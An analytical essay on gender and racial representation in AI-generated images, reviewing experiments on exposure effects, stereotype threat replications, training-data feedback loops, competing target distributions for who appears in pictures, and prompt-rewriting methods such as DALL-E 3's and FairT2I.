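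A recent experiment links AI pictures to the treatment of real people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to assess job applicants. Each participant saw the same twelve real applicants, mixed with eight profiles whose photographs were all real, all retouched or all AI-generated. Participants who saw the AI faces recommended 72.5 per cent of the twelve for an interview, compared with 77.4 per cent among those who saw only real, unretouched faces, a difference of about one recommendation for every twenty applicants. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

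This experiment tested exposure to attractive faces, not the absence of a group. The researchers chose AI faces that people rated highly, at 5.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. This gap is larger than the average gap for any image generator in their study. The two sets of faces also differed in demographic mix and in how polished they looked, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. But it shows that generated pictures can affect a decision about someone who isn't in them, which is how a representational harm could lead to an allocative one.

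It is unclear how long any of these effects last. Glickman and Sharot did not test this. Guilbeault and colleagues tested participants' unconscious associations and repeated the test three days later. The picture group still showed more bias than the control group, but the researchers call these results only suggestive because scores on this test had varied between their studies. In a longer study described in PsyPost's *Teens who frequently watch girlboss content exhibit lower professional sexism* (2023), watching films, series and social media that show women in charge had no effect on teenagers' sexism about work four months later.

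### A few members of a group, or none

The experiments on jobs tested skewed sets of pictures, not the complete absence of a group. Vlasceanu and Amodio's most male-dominated set still included one woman in ten, and 15 per cent of Glickman and Sharot's generated managers were not White men. Neither study compared a set with no women to one with a few. A single woman might be enough to show viewers that women do the job, in which case complete absence would be much worse than a strong skew. Or viewers might hardly notice the difference.

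A skew can look the same as an absence to someone who sees only a few pictures. If a model draws women in 10 per cent of its pictures, a set of four will have no women about two times in three. Chien and Danks point out that order matters too. If a model showed 100 male computer scientists, then 100 women and then 100 genderqueer people, most viewers would see only men because they would stop after the first few pictures.

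A group can also appear often enough and still be portrayed worse than others. Alvero and colleagues asked 27 image generators for equal numbers of faces from 14 racial, ethnic and national categories. On their two main automated measures of attractiveness, White faces scored higher than Black faces by 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations, a difference that equalising the number of faces would not remove. In photographs of real people, the gaps were only 0.23 and 0.38, so a general bias toward White faces in the measuring software cannot fully explain the result.

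### What users say about being left out

The argument about exclusion holds only if members of a missing group notice the absence and feel excluded by it. In a stronger version, they then aim lower or perform worse. Interviews can support the first claim, but supporting the stronger one requires evidence about what people do afterwards.

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 people who used Stable Diffusion. The researchers showed each participant two sets of 50 pictures, generated from prompts that matched the participant's nationality or gender, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from India". Participants ranked the pictures by how well they matched their expectations and discussed whether they saw themselves represented.

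Several participants described complete absences. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets of pictures and called the loss of Canada's diversity "pretty sad". A Bangladeshi woman saw no women among the pictures of "a person from Bangladesh". She thought the pictures of Bangladeshi women were fairly accurate, but none showed anyone from her Indigenous community, which she said was small but did exist.

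An Indian man from a city was more forgiving about the many pictures of rural life. He thought they made sense, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he complained that none of the pictures looked like him, when he had hoped that one or two would.

Fourteen interviews are useful for identifying kinds of reaction. If one user in five had a particular reaction, a random sample of 14 would include at least one such person about 96 per cent of the time. But such a small sample cannot show whether a reaction is rare or common, and this one wasn't random. The researchers say that their numbers may be too small to generalise from and that participants do not speak for their countries. The interviewers also asked participants directly whether they felt represented, which may have drawn their attention to gaps they would otherwise have ignored.

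The study also asked each of 133 people online to choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and rank them by how closely they matched what they expected. The picture that people most often ranked near the top was only the 40th most typical of the model's output by a similarity measure. This shows that the output differed from people's expectations, but not that it harmed them. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) used 17 interviews to explore how people perceived stereotypes and which pictures they preferred. Neither study followed participants to see whether their ambitions changed.

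### Stereotype threat and its replications

Some audits infer an effect on ambition or performance from older psychology research. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), an audit of two image generators, says that gender stereotypes affect people's goals and may impair their performance, but its research questions are about the images. The performance claim resembles stereotype threat theory, which holds that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group.

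The early evidence for this theory may be weaker than it first seemed. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* cites a meta-analysis of 47 laboratory studies, in which stereotype threat lowered women's mathematics scores by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. But researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, which can inflate such an average. Flore's dissertation, *Stereotype threat and differential item functioning*, reports signs of this bias in studies of schoolchildren.

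Larger studies have since failed to find the effect. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested 2,064 Dutch high school students for *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* and found no evidence that stereotype threat lowered girls' scores. They registered their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't change it to suit the results.

Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a well-known 2005 experiment eight times with a total of 1,502 people. In the original, which included 45 women, being told that a mathematics test measured differences between women and men lowered women's scores by 0.82 standard deviations. Among the 822 women in the replications, the estimated drop was 0.006, and the data are hard to reconcile with any drop larger than 0.15, including the earlier average of 0.22.

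The psychologist Mary Murphy defends the theory of stereotype threat in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She distinguishes the experience of threat from its effect on test scores. A woman may worry that others will judge her by a stereotype and still do well, especially if the test is easy and she wants to prove them wrong. Murphy argues that scores should fall only when the stereotype is on people's minds, the stakes are high and the test is very hard. She also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis, which finds that the effect on women's mathematics scores has weakened over time as the stereotype has faded. It finds that the effect of racial stereotypes on Black people's scores persists. A large study of Black students is under way.

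These conditions could explain some of the failures, but the explanation is more convincing if researchers specify the conditions before running an experiment. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replications, calls for this and adds that brief changes to a situation often have smaller and less general effects than psychologists first assumed.

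The replications remove most of the support for the claim that skewed AI-generated pictures lower women's mathematics scores. That support was already indirect, because the experiments used an explicit statement about a test rather than pictures. The replications provide much less evidence about whether a woman who never sees female engineers becomes less interested in engineering. Under Murphy's distinction, such pictures could still cause harm through worry or a weaker sense of belonging, but an audit that relies on this kind of harm would need to measure those feelings.

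### Outputs that return as training data

Skewed outputs could also make future outputs more skewed, as in the cycle that Dev and others proposed for non-binary people. Such a cycle would make a skew worse only if generated pictures and text made up a noticeable part of the new training data and each model exaggerated the skew it learned.

There is some evidence that online images reflect inequality in society. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, and later repeated the search in 52. In countries with greater gender inequality, more of the results showed men. The correlation was about 0.5, which leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained. Guilbeault explains that users can reinforce such patterns (Stanford University, 2024). When people click on pictures of female nurses, for example, the search engine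 becomes more likely to show similar pictures. This explanation is plausible, but it does not measure how much users' clicks change the results.

Glickman and Sharot measured several steps of a loop, using a task unrelated to social groups. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on the whole more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time, although the correct figure was 50. An image classifier trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65 per cent of the time. New participants then did the task with this classifier, giving their own answers before seeing its answers. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50 per cent to an average of 56 per cent, and reached 61 per cent by the end. The bias did not grow when people saw other people's answers instead. Participants who believed that the classifier was a person picked up less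 of its bias.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers gave it nearly perfect labels with a bias of three percentage points, its bias was also three points. When the labels were random except for the same small bias, it answered "sad" every time, because the faces gave it no useful information and the more common answer was more likely to be right. A generative model normally samples from several possible outputs, so it won't necessarily behave this way. The experiment also didn't complete the loop, because nobody trained a second classifier on the new participants' answers.

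A simple calculation shows what would determine the outcome for a generative model. Suppose a group makes up 30 per cent of real photographs. Each model learns the shares in its training data exactly, then exaggerates the differences between them by squaring each share and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Each later model trains on a mixture of real photographs and the previous model's pictures. After many rounds, the shares settle at the following values.

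| Generated pictures in the training data | Group's share of training data | Group's share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

As long as some real photographs remain in the mixture, the group becomes rarer but doesn't disappear. Without sharpening, its share would stay at 30 per cent on average, no matter how many generated pictures the developers used. The size of the feedback effect therefore depends partly on how much models amplify bias, which is disputed. If Seshadri and colleagues are right that most of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion came from a mismatch between captions and prompts, the loop could be weak for a model trained on generated pictures with similar captions. The loop can also increase the share of a group that a model already over-represents, such as women in some text models'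 stories about work.

### Measuring the harm itself

Chien and Danks want researchers to measure changes in people's beliefs and feelings directly, and they list existing psychological scales for doing so. In one of their examples, ChatGPT focuses on men in a conversation about soccer stars. To find out whether this harms a girl who plays soccer, a researcher could use a four-question scale of how competent she feels or a 23-question scale of feelings of inadequacy. She would have to answer the questions before and after the conversation, because a low score afterwards might have other causes.

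They recommend that psychologists and members of the affected groups help decide which harms to look for. Even then, detecting those harms would be difficult. A survey after every conversation would annoy users, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't. Many products don't know their users' gender or race, and asking would raise privacy concerns. Some harms might take years to appear, and by then it would be hard to separate the effect of a chatbot from that of school, family and television.

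Detecting small effects also requires large studies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,600 people in each, far more than in any of the exposure experiments above. Such effects could still matter. Chien and Danks note that a tiny change in each person's likelihood of applying for a job could add up to a substantial change in who applies.

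A direct test of absence would randomly assign people to see no members of a group, a few, or many over several weeks. It would then measure their beliefs about the group and, for members of the group, their sense of belonging and their plans. Comparing "none" with "a few" would show whether complete absence does more harm than a strong skew.

### A slight to equal standing

The remaining argument does not depend on these measurements. Suppose a town commissions a mural of its residents, and the mural leaves out everyone from one minority. Members of that minority could reasonably object that the town had presented itself as if they did not belong, even if a survey showed that the mural had changed nobody's attitudes or ambitions. On this view, a widely used model that never depicts a group likewise treats its members as less than equal.

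This argument depends on the premises that people are entitled to recognition as equals and that a model's outputs can deny them that recognition. The second is easier to dispute, because nobody decides who will appear in each generated picture the way a town council chooses what to put on its wall. But if a company learns from an audit that its model never depicts a group, and could fix this, it is making a choice when it leaves the model unchanged.

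An experiment that found no effect on viewers would not refute this argument. The argument still depends on evidence that the group is missing and that the omission fits a wider pattern of unequal treatment. Even someone who defines representational harm by its mental effects, as Chien and Danks do, could hold that the omission is wrong.

The argument also has a limit, because no small set of pictures can include every group. Even a model that matched Bangladesh's population exactly would leave a small Indigenous community out of many sets of 50 pictures. A complaint about equal standing is therefore stronger against a model that never draws the group than against a single set that omits it.

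Including more people can also reduce an advantage held by those who already appeared. Chien and Danks imagine a model that draws only White or Asian men as computer scientists. More varied pictures might make some men slightly less likely to imagine themselves in the job. Chien and Danks argue that men have no right to this advantage, because it comes from biased historical practices. They judge the change against a moral baseline on which anyone with the right skills can be a computer scientist. That baseline rules out a model that draws only men, but it doesn't determine how many pictures should show women.

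## Which distribution to aim at: the candidates and the case for each

Several proposals go further than Chien and Danks's baseline and give a number or a way to calculate one. The numbers differ widely, even for a simple prompt like "a chief executive".

In June 2026, Fortune (2026) counted 56 women among the heads of the 500 largest American companies, or 11.2 per cent. (An August article in Fortune (2026) gives 55.) The table shows how many women a model would draw under this and other targets. The last column shows how often a set of four pictures would include no women if the model chose each person's gender independently. ChatGPT made four pictures by default in 2023, according to leaked instructions described in *Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023).

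| Target for "a chief executive" | Women per 100 pictures | Sets of four with no women |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of the largest American companies | 11 | 62% |
| Heads of the largest companies in the world | 7 | 75% |
| American population | 51 | 6% |
| World population | 50 | 6% |
| Equal shares, two genders | 50 | 6% |
| Equal shares, three genders | 33 | 20% |
| Over-representation, at 70% | 70 | 1% |
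| Minimum presence, at 20% | 20 | 41% |
| Same share as the training data | unknown | unknown |

The figures of 70 and 20 per cent are only examples, because neither idea comes with a fixed number.

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, work through a similar request for ten pictures, which would show one woman under a proportional target, five under a uniform target and ten under an extreme substantive target. They also reviewed earlier audits and found that researchers rarely justify the standard they use. Audits of occupations often compare pictures with labour statistics, while studies of subjects that have no such statistics, such as facial expressions, tend to use equal shares. A result reported as bias in one study could therefore meet the standard used in another.

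### Matching the profession

If the pictures matched the profession's demographics, someone who saw a few hundred would get a roughly correct idea of who runs large companies. The developer would not have to decide what society ought to look like, and anyone could check the output against published figures. This target would also add women to the pictures of many occupations, including the scientists in Gupta and Brown's tests.

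The best-known case against accurate shares comes from Safiya Noble, who studies search engines. As *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* recounts, Noble found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and those for "nurses" mostly women. These results were roughly accurate for the United States at the time. But they arguably reinforced the association between women and lower-status work, and that association may be one reason fewer women become doctors. If so, accurate pictures would help preserve the inequality they reflect. In an extract published by Time from the 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble writes that search rankings "underscore women's historical and contemporary lack of status in society".

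Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments give this argument some support, although they suggest that the main drawback of accurate pictures may be a missed chance to weaken a stereotype.

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition* acknowledges that inaccurate pictures could make a system less reliable and less trusted by users. They could also hide the inequality they are meant to reduce. If a student illustrates a talk about business leaders with generated pictures, half of them of women, the audience might conclude that women already lead large companies as often as men do, and see no reason for further change. Users may not want such pictures either. In Richter and colleagues' survey, Americans tended to prefer the proportions they believed to be real.

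This reply is convincing when people treat the pictures as evidence about the profession. It is weaker when someone needs one picture for a slide, because that person hasn't asked how many women run companies, and a picture of a female chief executive isn't false. A chatbot could draw equal numbers of women and men and still answer "about 11 per cent" when asked what share of chief executives are women, but that would not help users who form an impression from the pictures and never ask.

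### Which companies, which country and which year

Anyone who wants accurate shares still has to choose a reference population. Fortune counted 34 companies with a female chief executive among the 500 largest in the world, or 6.8 per cent. That list leaves out the great majority of chief executives, who run much smaller companies, and a user who wants a picture of a chief executive may not have the head of a multinational in mind.

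The figures also change over time. Women led 7.4 per cent of the largest American companies in 2020, 10.4 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and 11.2 per cent in 2026, according to Fortune. A developer that fixed its target in 2020 would now depict a third fewer women than it would need to match the current share.

The choice of country makes a larger difference for race. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that lets users choose between equal shares, American statistics, global statistics and a target of their own. A language model looks up the figures, and in the paper's printed example it returns shares for doctors of 55.2 per cent White, 19.7 per cent Asian, 5.8 per cent Black and 19.3 per cent other. These figures resemble the American medical profession. If the system used them for a user in Nigeria, 79 per cent of sets of four doctors would include no Black people.

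Using the world's population creates the opposite problem for an American user. By Wei and colleagues' rough estimate, White people are about 11 per cent of the world's population, so 63 per cent of sets of four would show no White doctors.

Matching the profession's makeup in the user's own country would solve both problems, but it would also reproduce local exclusion. Women in a country where hardly any women run companies would see hardly any women in pictures of company heads. If Noble's argument is right, accurate pictures harm these users most. Supporters of local accuracy can reply that a foreign company would also need a good reason to show people a different country's workforce.

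In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) use official figures on gender and occupation from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States to assess ten language models in English, French and Norwegian. They measure how closely a model matches the real distribution separately from how closely it matches an ideal one, so a model could do well on the first measure without being judged fair.

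### From the profession to the population

Another option is to match the whole population. Women are about half the population in most countries, so the choice of country hardly affects the target for gender. The argument for this target is that a job ought to be open to everyone, so pictures of it should show the people who could hold it under fair conditions.

The whole population includes children, so for images of chief executives it seems reasonable to count only adults, and perhaps only adults with some management experience. Each restriction moves the target closer to the profession's current makeup. Counting only people with 20 years in senior management would build in any discrimination that had kept women from earlier promotions.

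The dispute between the two kinds of proportional target is therefore partly about causes. Someone who thinks women are scarce among chief executives because of unfair barriers has a reason to ignore the experience requirement, since those barriers also affect who gains experience, while someone who attributes the shortage mainly to people's free choices has a reason to keep it. A developer that chooses either target implicitly takes a position on what causes the shortage.

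Jung and colleagues call the choice of reference distribution a main challenge for their metric. They suggest several possible sources, including a face dataset with balanced numbers of each group, American labour statistics and figures from the United Nations. The metric measures the distance to whichever target is chosen, so it can't help choose one.

### Equal shares

A uniform target needs no statistics, so a developer can apply it to almost any prompt. Nizam and Davis use it as a fallback when their system finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person". The system then gives an equal share to each of six skin types, from very light to very dark. Nizam and Davis say there are no reliable figures for "someone living in poverty" either, but poverty rates for different groups are published, at least for the United States. Equal shares would hide a real inequality in that case.

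Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) make a moral argument for equal shares in *FACT-OR-FAIR*. They hold that nobody should project a group's statistics onto an individual. In one of their test scenarios, a supermarket guard has to decide which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a shoplifting incident, knowing only each person's name, age, gender and race. None of these details shows who stole anything, so Huang and colleagues want the model to choose at random. Over many trials, each group would then be chosen equally often.

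The principle is persuasive when a model is used to judge a person, but it gives less support to equal shares in pictures. Drawing 11 per cent of chief executives as women doesn't imply that any particular chief executive is a man. The principle does count against always drawing a man because most chief executives are men, but shares of 11 and 50 per cent both avoid that mistake.

Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy limits how evenly a model can spread its answers. They test factual questions, such as which gender has the higher employment rate, and measure evenness with entropy scaled from 0 to 1. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with frequency a, then:

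highest possible evenness = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time can score at most 0.47 for evenness, and one that is always right scores 0. Accuracy and evenness conflict only when the same answers are scored for both. A model that can tell factual questions from open requests can answer the questions accurately and still vary the people in its pictures.

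### Equal shares of which categories?

The largest weakness of a uniform target is that it depends on how the developer divides people into categories. With two gender categories, women make up half of the generated chief executives. If the developer adds a non-binary category, women fall to a third, even though nothing has changed about women or the job. Non-binary people also make up a third, which is far above any estimate of their share of the population.

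Under equal shares, a racial group's share also depends on how the categories are drawn. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, has seven categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Each would get one seventh of the pictures, or 14.3 per cent. East and Southeast Asian people together would get twice as many pictures as Black people because they have two categories. If someone divided the Black category into African and Caribbean, the combined Black share would rise to two eighths, or 25 per cent, and each of the other six groups would fall to 12.5 per cent.

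A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* quotes an instruction that told ChatGPT to give all "descents" an equal probability when it wrote prompts for the image model DALL-E 3. The examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. If ChatGPT had used only these six, White people would have received two of the six shares, as both "Caucasian" and "White", and East Asian people would have received none. Because the six were only examples, the instruction's actual effect is uncertain.

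Under a proportional target, dividing a group does not change its total share. If a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population is split in two, the parts might get 6 and 4 per cent, which still add up to 10.

Supporters of equal shares can reply that some categories matter more than others. They might choose groups that have faced exclusion, or publish a fixed list so that nobody could gain by dividing a category later. They could also give equal shares to a few broad groups and then divide each share among smaller ones. These rules are workable and don't require population statistics, but somebody still has to decide which groups count as broad or excluded.

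Selecting groups at random still requires a target distribution, because a random draw needs a probability for each group. Richter and colleagues mention random selection as another proposal, one that Hacker and others rejected as probably too complex.

### Deliberate over-representation

An equal split between women and men would make women's share of generated chief executives more than four times their share among the heads of the largest American companies. A substantive target, in Richter and colleagues' sense, would raise women's share above half. Richter and colleagues cite a suggestion by Friedrich and others that temporarily over-representing a group, for example in advertisements, could make people more aware of discrimination.

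Affirmative action gives some preference to members of excluded groups. The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and Thomas Nagel both defended it. Thomson saw it as compensation for exclusion from work, and Nagel argued that it can serve the common good without doing an injustice to anyone.

These defences concern jobs and university places, and they apply differently to pictures. A common objection to preferential hiring is that another applicant loses the job. That objection has little force here, because no man loses a job when a model draws a woman. But Thomson's defence also loses much of its force, because the picture doesn't compensate any woman who was denied a promotion. The case for over-representation in pictures therefore has to rest mainly on its effects.

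The evidence for those effects is limited. Vlasceanu and Amodio's mostly female sets shifted people's assumptions, but only about little-known occupations, and people have firmer expectations about chief executives.

It is also unclear how far over-representation should go. A model could show women in 60, 70 or 100 per cent of its images of chief executives. A developer could tie the policy to real-world progress, for example by ending it once women make up half of chief executives. But women's share of the heads of the largest American companies has risen by an average of about 0.6 percentage points a year since 2020. At that pace it would take about 60 years to reach half, so a policy meant to be temporary could last for decades.

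Over-representation also requires deciding which roles are desirable. Showing more women as chief executives might help women, but showing more women as thieves presumably would not. Proportional and uniform targets do not require this decision, though their supporters may dislike some of the results. Under a proportional target, outputs depicting someone in poverty would more often show members of poorer groups, and under a uniform target, half of all thieves shown would be women.

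### Fidelity to the training data

A developer could instead aim to reproduce the shares in the training data. Richter and colleagues draw on a distinction by Evans and others between truthful and honest AI systems. A system is truthful if its output matches the world, and honest if its output reflects what it learned. On this account, a model trained on pictures in which 15 per cent of chief executives were women would be honest if 15 per cent of the chief executives it drew were women, whatever the real figure was.

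A practical advantage of matching the training data is that developers can look for faults without first agreeing on an ideal society. If women are 15 per cent of the chief executives in the data but 3 per cent in the output, some step such as sampling or preference tuning has probably reduced their share, and the developer can look for that step.

But the training data reflects who took pictures, what they chose to photograph and what the developer's filters removed. For text, *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) compared language models' choices about who does which job with people's beliefs and with American labour statistics, and found that the choices matched the beliefs more closely. A model that reproduces such data faithfully could therefore repeat a stereotype that is no longer accurate. It would then be honest in Evans's sense but not truthful.

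The training data also doesn't provide a single share. The share of women in an occupation can depend on whether one counts every training picture or only those whose captions don't mention gender, as it did for engineers in Seshadri and colleagues' study. A developer that wanted to match the data for chief executives would have to choose between the two figures.

Defenders of fidelity can make the weaker claim that it is a minimum duty not to make the data's skew worse. That duty is easier to justify, but it doesn't determine who should appear. OpenAI had this limited aim when it reweighted its filtered data.

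### A minimum for every group

A minimum-presence rule guarantees each group at least a stated share and takes the rest of the distribution from another target. Suppose that target is women's share of the heads of large American companies, which is 11.2 per cent. A 5 per cent minimum would not change women's share, but a 20 per cent minimum would raise it to 20 per cent.

The leaked instructions that Willison describes included a weak rule of this kind. They told ChatGPT that the people in a given occupation should not all have the same gender or race. One woman in a hundred pictures would satisfy it.

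The rule deals directly with absence while changing accurate shares less than a uniform target would. It also fits the argument about equal standing, which is strongest when a model never draws a group. Noble makes this kind of complaint in the Time extract, where she says that Google's idea of what a professor looks like did not account for Black women professors like her. Including a few Black women in the pictures would answer that complaint without making them half of the professors shown.

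A fairness measure can miss the complete absence of a group unless it includes a rule that checks for it. Huang and colleagues' combined score partly measures whether a model gives different answers when asked which group ranks highest and which ranks lowest. A model that answers "male" to every question treats both kinds of question alike, so it gets a perfect fairness score of 1 even though it never mentions women. They accept this result because such a model doesn't favour either gender, but it is a serious gap for anyone concerned with missing groups.

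### Small groups in small sets

The case for a minimum is strongest for small groups, because a proportional target leaves them out of nearly every set of pictures. If a group should appear in 1 per cent of pictures, the chance that a set of four includes none of its members is:

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96

Better planning cannot avoid this, because a hundred pictures make 25 sets of four and the group's one picture can appear in only one of them. The other 24 sets, or 96 per cent, must leave the group out.

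A supporter of proportional shares can answer that four pictures cannot show everyone and that frequent users see many more than four. Someone who views 25 sets has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the group at least once. But that does little for a person who asks for one set and finds nobody like themselves. A group needs about 16 per cent of the pictures to appear in half of all sets of four, and at most six non-overlapping groups could have that share at once.

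The same arithmetic limits the minimum-presence rule. With 20 separate groups, minimums of 5 per cent each add up to 100 per cent, and the rule becomes a uniform target. With the 28 combinations of two genders, two age bands and seven races, a 5 per cent minimum is impossible. A 1 per cent minimum would reserve 28 per cent of the pictures and leave 72 per cent for the other target.

Minimums for single traits are easier to meet than minimums for combinations of traits, because one picture can count towards several. A picture of an older Black woman who uses a wheelchair would count towards the minimums for age, race, gender and disability. However, a model could meet every minimum and still leave out a combination, such as young Black women.

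Critics can also say that any minimum is arbitrary. One way to choose it is to start from what users see. Suppose a typical user sees 100 generated people a month, and the aim is for each group to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Each group then needs a share of about 3 per cent. The aim is still a value judgement, but people can discuss it more easily than a bare percentage. A 3 per cent minimum doesn't guarantee a good portrayal, since a model could meet it by always drawing the same token figure in the background.

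### Historical facts

None of these targets suits a prompt about particular people or events. A picture of the founders of the United States should show the people who founded it, and equal shares would make it inaccurate. Jung and colleagues give the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament, where a model should not be penalised for drawing only men. Google's Gemini became notorious in 2024 for drawing people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms.

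In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much factual accuracy historical pictures lose when the prompt asks for diversity. They collected 756 cases, each pairing an event with a group of people who took part in it, and used Wikipedia to establish the participants' race or gender. They then asked DALL-E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion for pictures, with and without a phrase calling for diversity, and used a face classifier to record which groups appeared.

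With plain prompts, DALL-E 3 correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups about 65 per cent of the time. Adding either of two diversity phrases lowered this to between 56 and 57 per cent. Its pictures already showed an average of 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record supported, and the phrases raised this to at least 2. The exact figures are uncertain because race classifiers make many mistakes, but those mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the change between prompts.

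Historical accuracy doesn't always favour the dominant group. A model that draws the ENIAC's six female programmers as men makes the same kind of mistake as one that changes the race of the American founders. When Wan and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 historical information from Wikipedia along with the diversity phrase, its accuracy on race rose to about 69 per cent, higher than with the plain prompt.

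Many prompts fall between a named event and an open request. "A Roman senator" doesn't name anyone, but it settles gender, because all Roman senators were men. "A person in ancient Rome" leaves gender open, because women lived there too. A target distribution applies only to the details that the prompt and the historical record together leave open.

### Fiction and the value of variety

Fiction may have no population for a proportional target to match. One participant in the OpenAI forum thread called a South Asian dark elf a "small and hilarious price to pay" for reducing bias in DALL-E 3's pictures. But elves have no real population, so the picture can't be inaccurate unless the user has a particular fictional world in mind. In such cases, the remaining options are equal shares, a minimum for each group, or whatever the author asks for.

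A realistic story is harder to classify. A novelist who sets a story in the boardroom of a large American company may want readers to notice only one woman at the table, and accurate shares would serve that purpose better. Another may want a female chief executive whose gender nobody remarks on, and equal shares would probably suit that story better. Both choices are reasonable, and the prompt "write a story about a chief executive" doesn't show which one the user wants.

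Dhingra suggests judging such cases by the purpose of the task. "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?" has one correct answer, so a model that varies its answer will sometimes be wrong. A model must also be consistent in refusing dangerous requests. In creative writing, however, users want varied ideas, and in portrayals of society, variety keeps a model from showing only the dominant group.

The last two purposes call for different kinds of variety. Ten stories about chief executives could include a suitable mix of people but all have the same plot. They could also have ten original plots and ten male heroes, which might satisfy a reader who wants novelty but would leave out women. A developer that measures only how much a model's stories differ could therefore miss an absent group.

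Dhingra also gives cases where one request has several purposes. A person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs consistent facts about dosages but a varied list of treatments. In medicine, leaving out a patient's age or race can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. Dhingra's framework identifies these conflicts without prescribing how to resolve them.

The same division can apply within a single picture. If a user asks for the signing of the American Declaration of Independence with a crowd in the street outside, the historical record shows that the signers were White men. It doesn't identify the people in the street, but Philadelphia in 1776 had many women and Black residents, so a crowd of only White men would be a poor guess.

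## How developers steer outputs towards a target, and what has gone wrong

Once a developer has chosen a target, it can steer outputs towards it by changing the prompt the model receives, the way the model generates an image, or the model itself. Changing the prompt is the cheapest option and has the longest record in commercial products, including one very public failure.

### Rewriting the prompt

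In July 2022 OpenAI began adding words to some of the prompts users typed into its image model DALL·E. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the system inserted terms such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" without showing them to the user. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, that it did this when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in "firefighter", to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population".

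Prompt rewriting changes only the text of the user's request. A program checks whether the request leaves someone's identity unspecified. If it does, the program picks an identity, adds it to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the image model. ChatGPT did this for DALL·E 3, released in 2023. OpenAI had found in an early trial that the people in the images were mostly White, young and female, so it adjusted the instructions ChatGPT followed when writing prompts.

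OpenAI also tried a more thorough version, in which a second language model revised ChatGPT's prompt. OpenAI scored each version on how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. The original instructions scored 60.8, the adjusted instructions 64.0, and the adjusted instructions with the best-performing second model 77.1. These scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI released the adjusted instructions without the second model, which would have made the product slower and more complex.

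Rewriting a prompt can also change things the user cared about. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. Words added to describe one person can also change how another is drawn. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, DALL·E 3 also drew the violinist beside him as Asian, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. The violinist did not change in the same way when the guitarist was described as African. The same kind of edit can therefore change two groups' shares by different amounts.

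### Setting the shares in advance

When developers instruct a language model to vary people's identities, the model has to do the sampling itself. Tuned models often sample badly, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, use an ordinary program to do the sampling instead. A language model reads the prompt and lists the categories the prompt leaves open, such as gender, with the possible values of each, such as male, female and non-binary. The program picks a value at random, using probabilities set by the developer, and adds it to the end of the prompt, giving, for example, "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". The image model then draws the picture as usual.

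The reasoning behind this treats a model's output as a mixture:

P(picture | prompt) = sum over identities z of P(z | prompt) × P(picture | prompt, z)

FairT2I separates how often a model depicts each identity from how it depicts people of that identity. It replaces the first with the target distribution and leaves the second unchanged. If a model depicts female doctors in a stereotyped way, FairT2I will produce more of those stereotyped pictures.

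The developer can set the target anywhere between real-world shares and equal shares with a temperature, T:

P(z | prompt) ∝ (real-world share of z)^(1/T)

Raising the temperature reverses the sharpening that makes small groups rarer. Women make up 11.2 per cent of the heads of the largest American companies. If a model reproduces that share at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 2 raises it to 26 per cent, 5 raises it to 40 per cent, and very high temperatures bring it close to half.

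Sakurai and Sato tested only equal shares. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate nine pictures for each prompt and had 20 people rate the sets from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o listed the categories, the average diversity rating for pictures of professions rose from 2.79 to 3.92. The image quality rating hardly changed, but the rating for how well the pictures followed the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79.

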